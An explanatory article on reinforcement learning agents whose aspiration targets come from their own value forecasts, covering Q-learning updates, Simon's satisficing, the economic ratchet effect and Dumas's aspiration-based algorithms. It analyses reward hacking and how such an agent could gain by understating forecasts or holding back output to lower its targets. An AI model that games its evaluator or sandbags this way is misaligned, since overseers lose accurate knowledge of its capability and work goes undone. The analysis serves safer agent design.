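# Self-serving value estimates in agents whose targets come from their own forecasts

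## What is an agent that takes its targets from its own forecasts?

A learning agent is a program that improves its choices by acting and observing the results. Most such agents try to collect as much reward as they can. Others aim for a target, a result that counts as good enough, and some of these calculate the target from their own estimate of what they can achieve. Sales managers often set quotas in a similar way. For example, a manager might ask a salesman for a forecast in January and set his quota for the year at 80% of it. The forecast then both predicts his sales and determines how many will count as a success, so a salesman who forecasts too little gets an easier quota. Likewise, an agent that bases its target on its own estimate might do better by its own standard when that estimate is wrong.

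### How an agent learns an estimate

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from numerical rewards. The *return* is the total reward an agent collects in an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. Designers often discount later rewards by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps later counts as 8.1. An agent cannot know its return in advance, so it has to learn a *value estimate*, a prediction of the return from a given state of its surroundings or from a given action in that state. The prediction for an action is called a Q-value, written Q(s, a) for action a in state s.

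Dumas (2023), in *Satisficing Reinforcement learning*, sets out the widely used algorithm for learning these numbers, Q-learning. After each action the agent adds the reward r it has just received to the discounted value of the best action open to it in the new state s′:

y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

It then moves its old estimate part of the way towards y, by a fraction α (alpha), the learning rate:

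new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α · (y − Q(s, a))

Suppose the old estimate is 10, the reward 2, the best Q-value in the next state 12, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. Then y = 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 12.8. The gap between y and the old estimate is 2.8, a tenth of that is 0.28, and the new estimate is 10.28. Most of y is itself an estimate, so a mistake about the next state spreads backwards to this one. (Textbooks call y the "target" of the update. It has nothing to do with a target in the sense of a return that the agent aims to reach.)

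An agent that maximizes can choose well even when its value estimates are quite inaccurate. If two actions are truly worth 5 and 8 and the agent estimates them at 1 and 2, it still picks the better one. *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, a post from the same internship as Dumas's report, explains that a maximizer only needs to rank the best action first, whereas an agent that aims for a target needs estimates close to the true values. With the same estimates of 1 and 2, an agent that aims for a return of 6 will conclude that 6 is out of reach.

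### Good enough instead of best

The idea of aiming for a target is older than reinforcement learning. Economists in the 1950s commonly described a rational person as someone who ranks every possible outcome and picks the action with the best prospects. The economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), saw no evidence that people do this when a choice is at all complex. He proposed a cruder scheme in which a person sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, with the boundary at what psychologists call the aspiration level, and takes the first satisfactory option. His example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. An offer of $25,000 would be better than one of $16,000, but Simon pointed out that offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before he sees the next. In a 1956 sequel, Simon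 named this behaviour *satisficing* and argued that people and animals adapt well enough to satisfice but do not, in general, optimize.

Simon discusses in an appendix how the seller might arrive at his $15,000 acceptance price. If the seller knows how likely each price is on each future day, his best acceptance price for today is the sale price he can expect if he refuses today's offers and sets his later prices optimally. His target then comes from a forecast. A seller without this knowledge starts high and adjusts his price as offers come in. In either case the seller wants money, and a bad forecast costs him some. If he wanted only the satisfaction of getting his price, a low forecast would help him by setting a price that is easier to get.

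Simon used targets to spare the chooser computation, but AI safety researchers came to them out of worry about what a powerful maximizer does with a reward that captures its designers' wishes imperfectly. Dumas shows the standard small example of what researchers call reward hacking, in which an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect bonuses instead of racing. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) formalize this worry in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They state conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a fixed, misspecified objective over outcomes tends towards catastrophe, and under which limiting its capability by the right amount yields valuable results. Their theorem is an argument for some limit on optimization, but they do not propose aspiration levels as that limit.

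That step belongs to SatisfIA, a research project on non-maximizing agents that Jobst Heitzig leads at PIK, the climate research institute in Potsdam. The group's paper *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) argues that maximization often produces extreme or nonsensical actions. Many courses of action can meet a moderate goal, so the agent can choose among them based on safety.

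Simon's satisficing rule accepts anything above the aspiration level, so a maximizer also counts as a satisficer, as Dumas notes. *Aspiration-based Q-learning* quotes the safety researcher Stuart Armstrong's stronger point that an agent able to modify itself could very easily reach its satisfactory level by becoming a maximizer. The SatisfIA designs therefore aim for an expected return *equal* to the target, but this is only a partial defence. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer (2024), in *Formal framework, basic algorithm*, imagine an agent tasked with restoring the global mean temperature to its pre-industrial level. It could succeed on average by randomizing, with suitable odds, between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

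### The four parts of the loop

One example is a robot that picks apples and aims for 80% of what it expects to be able to pick. Its work each day passes through four parts.

| Part | Job | One day in the orchard |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | Produces the value estimate | Predicts 50 apples |
| Target rule | Turns the forecast into a target | Takes 80% of 50, which is 40 |
| Policy | Chooses the actions | Brings in 44 apples |
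| Evaluator | Compares the result with the target and issues reward, approval or a loss | Approves, since 44 exceeds 40 |

The forecaster then learns from the day's harvest, which changes the next target. With a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate moves from 50 to 49.4, and tomorrow's target is about 39.5 apples. If the forecaster starts from 30 instead, the target drops to 24. A harvest of 26 apples then earns the same approval that 44 earned before, and nothing in the loop detects that the harvest is 18 apples smaller.

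Real programs rarely keep these jobs fully separate. In a plain Q-learner, the policy is little more than a rule for choosing an action from the Q-values, so the forecaster and policy share all their learned parameters. The forecaster also learns from the episodes that the policy generates, so if the policy stops trying an action, the forecaster stops getting new evidence about it. The target rule is usually a line of arithmetic on the forecaster's output, with nothing to learn.

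The evaluator's position varies more. *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets* (2024) describes a method in which a neural network learns the Q-values and the agent scores an action by the gap between that action's Q-value and an aspiration level. The evaluator here compares a forecast with the aspiration level while the agent is choosing an action, before any result is in. If a design also computes the aspiration level from the same Q-values, both sides of the comparison come from the forecaster.

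Parts of an agent can share parameters without sharing an objective. In ordinary Q-learning, the forecaster is trained only to shrink the gap between its estimate and y, and it isn't rewarded for having an easy target. If a designer instead trains the whole system on the evaluator's approval, training adjusts every parameter that affects approval. Those include the parameters behind the forecast, because a lower forecast lowers the standard for approval.

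### Three places to put a target

A designer can fix the target in advance. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer prove that an agent with a correct model of its environment can achieve a fixed target in expectation if and only if the target lies between the lowest and highest expected returns that any policy can achieve. A target of forty apples may therefore be attainable in one orchard and far too high in another.

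The effect of a misplaced target on behaviour is easiest to see in a bandit task, where an agent repeatedly chooses among several "arms" that pay out at unknown rates, like a row of slot machines. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026) study a satisficing rule for such tasks in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*. The agent scores each arm by subtracting the aspiration level from the arm's average payout so far and multiplying the difference by that arm's share of all past trials. It then picks the arm with the highest score. Suppose two arms pay 1 unit, one with probability 0.4 and the other with probability 0.6.

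- With the level at 0.8, both arms fall short and both scores are negative. The agent turns to whichever arm it has neglected, because a small share shrinks the shortfall. Over time the scores balance where the worse arm gets one third of the trials, and the agent goes on giving it a third for ever.
- With the level at 0.3, both arms qualify, and a large share now raises an arm's score. If early luck gives the worse arm more than three quarters of the trials, the agent tends to stay with it.
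- With the level at 0.5, only the better arm qualifies, and the agent settles on it.

Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, had proved that the rule's total loss, compared with always choosing the best arm, stays finite when the level is set to its "optimal" value. Shinriki and colleagues place that value midway between the true payout rates of the best and second-best arms. But if the agent or its designer already knew those rates, there would be little need for the agent to learn. When Shinriki and colleagues let the agent adjust an unattainable level from evidence, its losses in simulation went down. This shows that an adjustable target can help in simple bandits when the agent gets no reward for reaching the target and so has no incentive to move it.

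One way to make the target movable is to use a *relative aspiration*, which sets the target at a fixed fraction of the way from the lowest estimated value to the highest. If the fraction is one half and the estimated bounds are 20 and 60 apples, the robot aims for 40. In a poor orchard with bounds of 5 and 15, it aims for 10. Several SatisfIA algorithms build on this method, which keeps the target feasible as long as the bounds are right.

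The other way is to adapt the target to experience. Simon suggested, as what he called a vague principle, that the aspiration level rises when a person finds satisfactory options easily and falls when they are hard to find. *Case-Based Optimization* gives a definite rule of this kind, in which the new level is an average of the old level and the best average performance so far. Simon thought such adjustment was convenient because failure would lower the level and so "bring satisfactory solutions into existence". For example, a seller who lowers his price after a bad month has received no better offers, but some of the offers he used to refuse are now satisfactory. The adjustment is sensible if he has learned that the market is weak, but his own record of success looks just as good if he has merely talked himself into thinking so.

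### Error, drift and incentive

An estimate can sit below the truth for quite different reasons, and the number alone will not reveal which one is at work.

Ordinary *estimation error* comes from too little evidence or a poor method. A commuter with a new job guesses that the drive takes 30 minutes when it takes 45. He gains nothing from the mistake, and he corrects it after a week of driving.

*Drift* is a change in the estimate that the learning loop causes even though no part of the system benefits from it. Suppose a baker bakes as many loaves as she expects to sell, then averages her old forecast with the day's sales to get a new one. She starts at 80. On a slow day she sells only 70 loaves, so her forecast falls to 75. The next day 90 people want bread, but she has only 75 loaves and sells them all, so her forecast stays at 75. Her forecast can fall on slow days but never rise on busy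 ones. She loses sales as a result, and her figures don't include the customers she turned away.

An agent has an *incentive to shift the estimate* when it would score higher on its objective if the estimate moved, and it has a way to move it. The salesman with the 80% quota meets both conditions if he earns a bonus for beating the quota and writes the forecast himself. If his manager writes the forecast from market data the salesman can't influence, he still has a stake in the forecast but can't change it.

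These problems need different fixes. More data helps the commuter, but it does not help the baker as long as she records sales instead of demand. The salesman may already have excellent data, and his forecast would rise if the manager stopped using it to set the quota. *Aspiration-based Q-learning* reports bandit tests in which Q-values that were too low made the agent too pessimistic about what it could achieve, so it missed its targets. This points to error, perhaps with some drift as exploration died away. An incentive is an unlikely explanation, because the mistake made the agent do worse by its own standard.

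The baker's forecast also limits what she can sell, which makes it a *performative forecast*, one that changes the outcome it predicts. If 90 people want bread every day, a forecast of 75 comes true and so does a forecast of 60. Both are *self-consistent*, meaning correct given their own effect on the outcome. She would therefore not find the problem by checking her predictions against her sales, and the same may be true of an agent that stops working when it reaches its target.

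The salesman's manager could pay him for accuracy using a *proper scoring rule*, a reward formula whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports his true belief. That property is guaranteed only if the report affects nothing else, and the salesman's report also sets his quota. The manager could instead stop asking for forecasts and keep the old quota permanently. This *frozen target* removes the salesman's reason to distort his forecast, but it leaves him with an impossible quota when the market collapses and a trivial one when it booms. Designers of learning agents face the same choice unless they can keep the link from forecast to target while removing the gain from a false forecast.

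## When does such an agent gain from a low estimate, and when from a high one?

A salesman whose quota is 80% of his own forecast has a reason to want a low forecast. If head office also allocates travel money in proportion to forecasts, he has a reason to want a high one too. Which reason is stronger depends on how much each unit of forecast adds to his quota and to his travel money. The same comparison applies to a learning agent.

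Write the agent's payoff, meaning the score that its objective gives to an episode, as U(g, T(v), v). Here g is the return, v is the value estimate, and T(v) is the target that the target rule computes from v. The final v is there because a forecast can affect the payoff without passing through the target, as it does with the travel money. If the return stays the same, a small rise in the forecast changes the payoff at the rate

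dU/dv = (∂U/∂T) · T′(v) + ∂U/∂v

Raising the estimate changes the agent's payoff by the target's effect on the payoff times the slope of the target rule, plus any direct effect of the estimate. The agent gains from a low estimate if this sum is negative and from a high one if it is positive.

Suppose the salesman earns $1 for each unit he sells above quota. One more unit of forecast raises his quota by 0.8 units, which costs him $0.80. If it also brings him $0.50 in travel money, the sum is −0.30 and he prefers a low forecast. With $1 in travel money the sum is +0.20, and he should exaggerate. (A new quota may also change how much he sells. But if he was already selling the amount that suited him best, a small change in sales hardly affects his payoff, so the sign stays the same.)

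A frozen target has a slope of zero, so the first term vanishes however the evaluator uses the target. The direct effect remains, so a salesman with a frozen quota still wants the travel money. The first term also vanishes if the payoff doesn't depend on the target. Jensen (2003), in *Paying People to Lie*, recommends this for companies. They would keep budget targets for planning but pay managers a fixed amount per unit of performance, regardless of the target. An agent built to aim for a target can't adopt this remedy without giving up that aim. The remedy may be incomplete even for people, since Jensen cites evidence that the psychological reward of meeting a goal is enough to make them game it.

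### Five kinds of payoff

Suppose the evaluator gives the apple-picking robot 10 points for reaching its target of 80% of the forecast and nothing otherwise, and each apple it picks uses battery charge worth 0.1 points. The robot does best by picking exactly the target number. With a forecast of 50, it picks 40 apples and keeps 6 points. With a forecast of 30, it picks 24 and keeps 7.6. If the harvest varied with the weather, a low forecast would help even if battery use didn't matter, because a lower target is easier to reach on a bad day. Jensen describes a sales executive at a beverage company who had this kind of payoff. The executive predicted much less demand than he expected so that he could easily beat the figure. The operations staff believed him, and his whole region ran out of the company's main product during a holiday season.

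A reward for each apple above the target also favours a low forecast, even when effort is no burden to the robot and the weather is good. The payoff is g − T(v), so lowering the forecast by one unit raises the payoff by 0.8 points. Each further cut adds the same amount, whereas a robot that only wants to meet its target gains little from further cuts once the target is trivial.

If the robot has to hit the target exactly, its payoff might be −(g − T)², which is zero for a hit and negative for a miss on either side. A robot that can bring in any number of apples up to 60 can hit a target of 24 as well as one of 40, so it is indifferent between the forecasts that set those targets. It gains from a different forecast only when the target is out of its reach. With a forecast of 90 and a target of 72, it misses by 12 and would do better with a lower forecast.

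A secondary criterion can break the tie, as performance and safety criteria do for the agents that Dima and colleagues design. If one of those criteria favours saving battery, a target of 24 is better than a target of 40, so the agent gains from a low forecast. It would gain from a high forecast if the criterion favoured inspecting as many trees as possible. The algorithm in that paper plans with a model of its environment and uses the criteria to choose actions, so the criteria don't affect the forecast. Training the forecaster on the same criteria would remove this protection against self-serving forecasts.

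An agent gains from a high estimate when the estimate itself wins approval or resources. Jensen recounts a lawsuit by Nina Aversano, who ran North American sales for the telecoms company Lucent. She claimed that the chief executive forced her to retire after she warned him that the growth projections were too high. If her account is right, an executive at Lucent did better with an optimistic forecast, at least until the results came in. A learning agent would face a similar incentive if its designers gave more computing time to whichever plan had the highest predicted return, or if an overseer approved only plans in which the agent was confident.

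A high estimate can also end a search. Someone looking for an apartment might decide to stop as soon as he finds one that he rates at 8 out of 10. If he is tired of viewings, he gains by talking himself into an 8. His target is frozen, so the gain comes entirely from the direct effect. He then has to live there, and a payoff that counted the apartment's true quality would weaken his incentive to exaggerate. *Contextual Exploration Using a Linear Approximation Method Based on Satisficing* (2021) shows that the satisficing rule for bandit tasks has the same structure, so an overestimate can stop the search too early. The agent has no incentive to make this error, because the rule doesn't reward stopping, but a penalty for each trial would create one.

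| Payoff | Formula | Effect of a higher forecast | Which estimate pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, with costly effort | Approval minus the cost of producing T | Raises the cost of passing | Low |
| Reward for surplus over the target | g − T(v) | Lowers the payoff by T′(v) per unit | Low |
| Hitting the target exactly | −(g − T(v))² | None while the target is within reach | Neither, until a secondary criterion breaks the tie |
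| Approval or resources for high forecasts | g + A(v), where A rises with v | Raises A | High |
| Search that stops at a fixed bar | Minus the cost of all trials | Saves the remaining trials once v clears the bar | High |

A real system may combine several of these, so we can't infer the direction of a bias from the target rule alone. The table also doesn't show how the agent would change its forecast. The salesman can write down a smaller number, but a robot whose forecaster learns from its harvests has to change its behavior, for example by picking fewer apples.

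### The ratchet effect

Soviet factory managers were in the robot's position. Bhaskar recounts in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* that a factory that met or exceeded its plan target received a higher target in later years, which weakened the manager's reason to produce more now. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. Roland (1990) points out that one can view plan targets as the planner's expectations of what an enterprise can produce. On that view, the planner makes the forecast and the manager influences it through his output.

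Martin Weitzman modelled the manager's choice in *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives* (1980). The manager weighs the reward for producing more today against the higher targets that follow. The model takes the rule for revising targets as given and assumes the planner follows it.

In a small example with the same structure, an agent can produce 6 or 10 units in each period and earns 1 for each unit above its target. Its first target is 5, and every later target is 80% of its first output. Output after the first period doesn't affect any target, so the agent produces 10 in each later period.

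| First output | Earned in the first period | Later target | Earned in each later period | Total with one later period | Total with two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| 6 | 1 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 11.4 |

If the agent holds back, it loses 4 now and gains 3.2 in each later period that uses the target. Without discounting, it gains overall only if at least two later periods use the target. Now suppose the agent discounts each later period by a factor δ (delta). With two later periods, it gains from holding back if 3.2 × (δ + δ²) exceeds 4, which requires a δ above about 0.72. If the periods go on forever, it gains for any δ above 5/9, or about 0.56. A less patient agent produces 10 from the start.

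The example depends on the first output permanently affecting the target. If each target were 80% of the latest output only, an agent that held back would lose 4 and gain back 3.2 once, so it would always be worse off.

Real formulas often have a longer memory. Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete (2025), in *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field*, describe how the Chilean drinks company CCU sets monthly sales goals. The formula adds 25% of last month's sales, 15% of the sales from the month before, 10% from the month before that, and 50% from the same month a year earlier. The weights add up to one, so an extra case of beer sold today adds a full case to later goals. If CCU paid a flat sum for each case above the goal, a salesman who didn't discount would earn nothing from that extra case in the end. (The actual commission depends on the ratio of sales to goal, so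 the loss is less exact.)

*Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) drops Weitzman's assumption of a fixed rule. In its model, a planner deals with a firm for two periods and doesn't know whether the firm's productivity is high or low. He pays a bonus per unit of output, observes what the firm produces, and then sets new terms for the second period, which he hasn't promised in advance.

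A highly productive firm that reveals itself in the first period makes no profit in the second, because the planner then knows how little he can pay it. It can instead imitate an unproductive firm by producing less, which sacrifices some first-period profit to keep some in the second. The firm imitates if the discounted gain exceeds the sacrifice, reveals itself if the sacrifice exceeds the largest possible gain, and randomizes in between. The unproductive firm makes no second-period profit in any case, so it does what is best for it in the first period.

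Freixas and colleagues work out an example in which a firm's costs rise with the square of its output. If the two possible productivities are 10 and 6 and the bonus is the same in both periods, their formulas imply that the productive firm is certain to reveal itself only if it values the second period at no more than 40% of the first. In *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, Laffont and Tirole (1985) study a related model where the agent's effort is also hidden, and find that no first-period scheme induces every type of agent to reveal its ability.

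Weitzman's assumption seems to better fit an agent with a built-in target rule, because the code keeps applying the rule as written. The model without commitment fits agents whose designers review the results after each round and rewrite the rule.

### What the agent has to know

The argument depends on the agent valuing later periods, knowing the target rule and being able to act on it. Evidence from workplaces suggests that it is easy to assume wrongly that the agent knows the rule.

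The salespeople at CCU seem to have understood their position well. In 2016 the company moved part of its sales force from goals set by individual supervisors to the published formula. Some supervisors had raised goals sharply after good months and others hardly at all, so the change reduced ratcheting for some salespeople and increased it for others. By comparing these groups, Bojilov and colleagues estimate that reducing a supervisor's ratcheting by one standard deviation raised sales by 19% on average. They estimate that removing ratcheting would raise sales by 34–39%, but treat this as an upper bound because no company could credibly promise to ignore past sales forever.

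In their daily data, sales also slow as salespeople near the month's goal. Compared with days when a salesperson was below 80% of the goal, sales were 11.8% lower at 90–100% of it and 27% lower beyond 120%. Bojilov and colleagues interpret this as salespeople holding back to avoid higher goals. However, the commission stops rising at 125%, and this cap may explain part of the slowdown at the top. It explains less of the slowdown below the goal.

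Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2023), in *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision*, found that warehouse workers held back almost no effort to keep their later targets low. They randomly assigned some of 1,294 new hires to a scheme in which working faster led to a more demanding target rate later. A fully rational worker in their model would have cut effort by at least 5.5%. The actual cut was 0.1%, which was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, which lasted ten months, the cut was 1.0%.

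These workers did care about money, since their effort had risen by 12.5% when the firm first added bonuses with fixed targets. They apparently failed to see how their current speed affected their future targets. When Abeler and colleagues gave the same workforce an online task with a simpler version of the scheme, the workers came very close to the rational optimum.

A program that plans with an explicit copy of its target rule would not have the warehouse workers' difficulty, because it could compute the totals of 9 and 11.4 before producing anything. An agent that learns by trial and error is closer to the workers, because it has to try a low first output and then connect that output with the easier targets that come later. A noisy rule or a long delay would make that connection harder to learn, but a designer could rely on this only while the agent remained a poor learner.

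A target that rises after good results doesn't prove that anyone has a reason to hold back. In *The Ratchet Effect*, Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2024) used nine annual surveys of senior managers and found that targets rose after a good year. Yet the managers found their new targets easier, so Matějka and colleagues reject the ratchet effect for this group. In the two-level example, the agent's capacity never changes, so a higher target is always harder to beat. But if a good result comes with a lasting improvement in what the agent can do, its target can rise while its surplus grows.

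### An agent that values only the present episode

If each period in the two-level example is a separate episode and the agent gives no weight to later ones, its δ is zero. Holding back would then lose it 4 and gain it nothing, so it produces 10. Similarly, Freixas and colleagues show that if the discount factor is low enough, their planner's best first-period bonus is the one he would choose if there were no second period. With extreme patience the outcome is much worse. In Gerardi and Maestri's *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect*, a firm and a worker become arbitrarily patient. If the firm thinks the worker is unlikely to be productive, it offers both types the same contract and never learns which type it has.

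Ordinary Q-learning with separate episodes comes close to this indifference by construction. The last step of an episode has no next state, so its update uses only the final reward. The estimated value of actions in one episode is therefore unaffected by the next episode's target.

This protects only against the ratchet effect. If the agent can lower its forecast before the evaluator uses it in the same episode, the signs in the table of payoffs stay the same, because none of them depends on the future. A salesman who plans to retire in December still wants a low quota in January. The protection also depends on where the episode ends. If the robot's episode lasts a day but the program sets a new target every hour, the robot can pick slowly in the first hour and have easy targets until evening.

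The designer can bring the longer horizon back by accident. For example, he might test many variants of the agent for three episodes each and keep the one with the highest total reward. A variant that always produces 10 scores 9, while one that always produces 6 in its first episode and 10 after that scores 11.4. The designer keeps the second variant, although its objective gives no weight to later episodes and it may contain no representation of the target rule.

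## What happens when the target is placed between learned bounds?

In 2023 Clément Dumas, a student intern at PIK supervised by Heitzig, modified Q-learning so that the agent aims for a return between the worst and the best it expects. Both bounds come from the agent's own forecasts, so an error in a forecast also moves the target. None of the resulting algorithms rewards the agent for having an easy target, so they show what forecasting errors can do without that incentive.

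### Relative aspiration

In each state the agent looks up its Q-values and sets its target at

target = min Q(s, a) + λ · (max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a))

The designer chooses λ (lambda), a number between 0 and 1. An agent with λ = 1 is an ordinary maximizer, and one with λ = 0 seeks the lowest return it can get. If the agent estimates the returns of three actions as 0, 6 and 10 and λ is 0.5, its target is 5.

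No single action here is worth 5, so the agent randomizes between the closest action below the target and the closest one above it. It takes the upper action with probability

p = (target − lower Q) / (upper Q − lower Q)

which is 5/6 in this case. It takes the action worth 6 five times out of six and the worthless one otherwise, for an average of 5. When an action is worth exactly the target, the agent simply takes it.

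The forecaster now has to predict the earnings of an agent that randomizes in this way. Dumas therefore changes one term in the Q-learning update, replacing the best Q-value in the next state with that state's target:

y = r + γ · [min Q(s′, a′) + λ · (max Q(s′, a′) − min Q(s′, a′))]

Dumas reports a proof by another intern that the Q-values converge for every λ.

Setting λ = 0.5 gives half of what is possible when actions affect only the reward, as in a repeated bandit task, where the expected return rises linearly with λ. This is not always true when actions also affect the next state. Dumas gives a counterexample with two choices in a row. One option at the start yields 0, and the other leads to a second state where the agent can collect either 20 or 0. In the second state the agent collects the 20 with probability λ, so reaching that state is worth 20λ. Its first choice is then between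 0 and 20λ, and it again takes the better option with probability λ. The expected return is therefore 20λ², which is 5 when λ = 0.5. A designer who wanted a return of 10 would need a λ of about 0.71.

The gap widens in longer tasks. If a task has ten choices and one wrong choice loses everything, an agent with λ = 0.9 gets only about 35% of the maximum. In Dumas's experiments, the return rose linearly with λ in the bandit task and roughly with its square in the boat race, so a designer can't tell from λ alone how much the agent will achieve.

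### How a low estimate changes the outcome

Suppose the forecaster values the best of the three actions at 6 when it is really worth 10. The estimated range then runs from 0 to 6, and the target falls from 5 to 3. The agent chooses with equal probability between the worthless action and one of the two actions it values at 6. If that action really is worth 6, the agent averages 3, which meets its target exactly but is 2 less than it would average with correct estimates.

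This error can last a long time. Even with correct estimates the agent mixed the actions worth 0 and 6, and it tried the best action only when exploring at random. The best action set the top of the range, but the agent had no other use for it. The forecaster therefore gets little evidence about a number on which the target depends, and it gets less as exploration fades. (If the coin toss happens to involve the underrated action, the agent collects 10 whenever it takes it and the estimate starts to recover.)

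With a fixed target, a low estimate has the opposite effect on the return. An agent that has to average 5 from two actions worth 0 and 10 should choose each half the time. If it believes the better action is worth 5, that matches the target exactly, so it takes that action every time and gets 10. But each trial returns more than the agent expected, which corrects the estimate. The table shows the results for different estimates of the better action when the agent correctly estimates the other at 0.

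| Estimate of the action worth 10 | Return with a fixed target of 5 | Relative target, λ = 0.5 | Return with the relative target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 8 | 6.25 | 4 | 5 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 10 | 5 |

With two actions, an agent with a relative aspiration takes the better one with probability λ as long as it ranks them correctly. Its behavior and return stay the same in every row, while its target rises from 2.5 to 10. If an evaluator rewarded this agent for each point of return above its target, a low estimate would increase the agent's reward without changing its behavior.

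The target can also influence the estimate. Shinriki and colleagues show that their satisficing rule for bandit tasks is equivalent to valuing each arm at a weighted average of its past payouts and the aspiration level, where the weight on the payouts is the arm's share of all trials. An arm that has paid 0.6 on average over a tenth of the trials gets an estimate of 0.78 if the aspiration level is 0.8. As the agent neglects an arm, its estimate moves towards the aspiration level. A high level therefore makes neglected arms look attractive again, but a low level makes a good neglected arm look worse than its record. If a designer calculated the level from these same estimates, a low level could reduce the estimates and so help to keep the level low.

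### Passing a target from step to step

Because λ predicts the return poorly, Dumas also tried giving the agent a target for the whole episode. After each step, the agent needs a new target for the rest of the episode. The new targets must be *consistent*, so that the reward plus the discounted next target equals the current target on average. They must also be *feasible*, so that each lies between the lowest and highest Q-values in the state the agent reaches. If both conditions hold at every step and the Q-values are correct, the expected return equals the original target.

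The obvious method is to subtract each reward from the target and divide the remainder by γ. Dumas calls this a *hard update*. It works like a shopper's running budget and is consistent by construction, but it can produce a target that no action can meet. In Dumas's example, an agent without discounting aims for 10, and its first action leads to one of two states with equal probability:

- In one state the agent has already collected 15. Its remaining target is −5, which it has no way to reach, so it finishes with 15.
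- In the other state it has collected 1. It aims for 9 more, gets them and finishes with 10.

The average is 12.5. To average 10, the agent would have to finish with only 5 in the second case, because it gets 15 in the first. The hard update can't produce this result because it uses only rewards the agent has received.

*Aspiration rescaling* passes on the target's relative position between the bounds instead of its amount. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer illustrate this with an agent that wants 2.5 apples on average and takes public transport to the market. It arrives before closing time on two trips out of three, and can then buy either 3 or 6 apples. A trip therefore yields between 2 and 4 apples on average, and 2.5 is a quarter of the way up that range. If the agent reaches the market in time, it aims a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75 apples, so it buys 6 with probability 1/4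 and 3 otherwise. Its average over all trips is two thirds of 3.75, or 2.5. Under a hard update, the agent would arrive with a target of 2.5, buy the minimum of 3 and average only 2.

For a learning agent the position is

λ′ = (Q(s, a) − L(s, a)) / (H(s, a) − L(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the return the agent expects from its action. L(s, a) is the return it would expect if it aimed for the lowest Q-value in the next state, and H(s, a) is the same for the highest. The next target lies a fraction λ′ of the way from the lowest to the highest Q-value in the state the agent reaches. Since the agent uses the same fraction in every next state, the reward plus the next target averages to Q(s, a). The agent chose its actions so that Q(s, a) would average to the current target, so the new targets are consistent.

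This guarantee covers only the average. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer mention an agent that can buy zero or one apple on each of two days and aims for one in total. With rescaling, it may toss a coin each day, which gives it a one in four chance of ending with none and the same chance of ending with two. A hard update would give it exactly one apple every time.

Rescaling also depends on accurate values for Q, L and H. In the bandit tests, the rescaling agent's low Q-values made it too pessimistic, and a two-round example shows how such pessimism can persist. In each round, the agent chooses between an arm that pays 0 and one that pays 10, and its target for the episode is 12. It should take the arm that pays 10 in the first round, then take it again with probability 0.2.

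Suppose the agent predicts a total of 10 if it starts with the good arm, and less if it starts with the other. Both predictions are below 12, so it takes the good arm. It knows that the total can now be anything from 10 to 20. Its prediction of 10 is at the bottom of this range, so λ′ is 0 and its target for the second round is 0. It takes the worthless arm and finishes with 10, exactly as it predicted. Learning therefore leaves the prediction where it is. If the agent had predicted 14, it would have aimed for 4 in the second round and averaged 14. (Dumas's full algorithm can also blend in the previous λ, which this example leaves out.)

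Every prediction between 10 and 20 is self-consistent here. The designer's target of 12 has no influence after the first step, because rescaling makes the agent calculate its next target from its prediction alone.

Dumas's remedy adds the missing amount back. The designer asked for 12 and the agent predicted 10, so the agent adds 2 to its second-round target. It now averages 12, and its prediction rises to match. However, early in training the agent might predict a total of only 1 from the good arm. The remedy then adds 11 to the next target even though the agent has just collected 10, so the agent takes the good arm again and finishes with 20. Dumas observed this side effect in training, where the corrected agent maximized its reward during early steps whatever its target was.

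The hard update would subtract the 10 points the agent received, leaving 2. The agent could then finish correctly once it had learned how many points each arm gives in the last round.

### Training the bounds separately

In the first rescaling algorithm, Q, L, H and the policy all depend on one another, so an error in one can spread to the rest. Dumas tried to avoid this by training the bounds, L and H, first. The designer picks a low and a high relative aspiration, for example 0.2 and 0.8, and trains one agent on each with the modified Q-learning update. L then comes from the low-aspiration agent and H from the high-aspiration agent.

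After this training the agent no longer needs to learn Q. If its target lies between L(s, a) and H(s, a), it uses the target as its forecast for that action. If the target is outside the bounds, it uses the nearer bound. With bounds of 10 and 20 and a target of 12, the forecast is 12, so the agent in the two-round example would pass on the right position and average 12. It could no longer get stuck on a forecast of 10 unless the bounds were wrong.

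The designer can also change the target without retraining and use safety criteria to choose among the mixtures of actions that meet it. But separate bounds might not stop an agent that stands to gain from a low target, because it might find a way to influence them.

Dumas tested the algorithms on three tasks, with neural networks in place of a table of Q-values:

- a repeated bandit task with noisy payouts;
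- a boat race on a grid, where the agent gets 3 points for entering an arrow tile in the right direction and loses 1 for any other move;
- an empty room, where the agent gets a reward only if it reaches the far corner, and a smaller one the longer it takes.

Dumas scaled the rewards so that a maximizer would get 1, gave the agents a range of targets, and measured how far their average returns were from those targets. With jointly trained estimates, hard updates were more stable than rescaling. When he blended the two methods, the blend performed well only if it contained very little rescaling.

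Training the bounds separately helped, but slowly. After 100,000 steps in the bandit task and the boat race, both bound-setting agents had settled on their final policies, but their Q-values were still too low. Hard updates performed about as well then as they did later. Rescaling took 1 million steps to match them.

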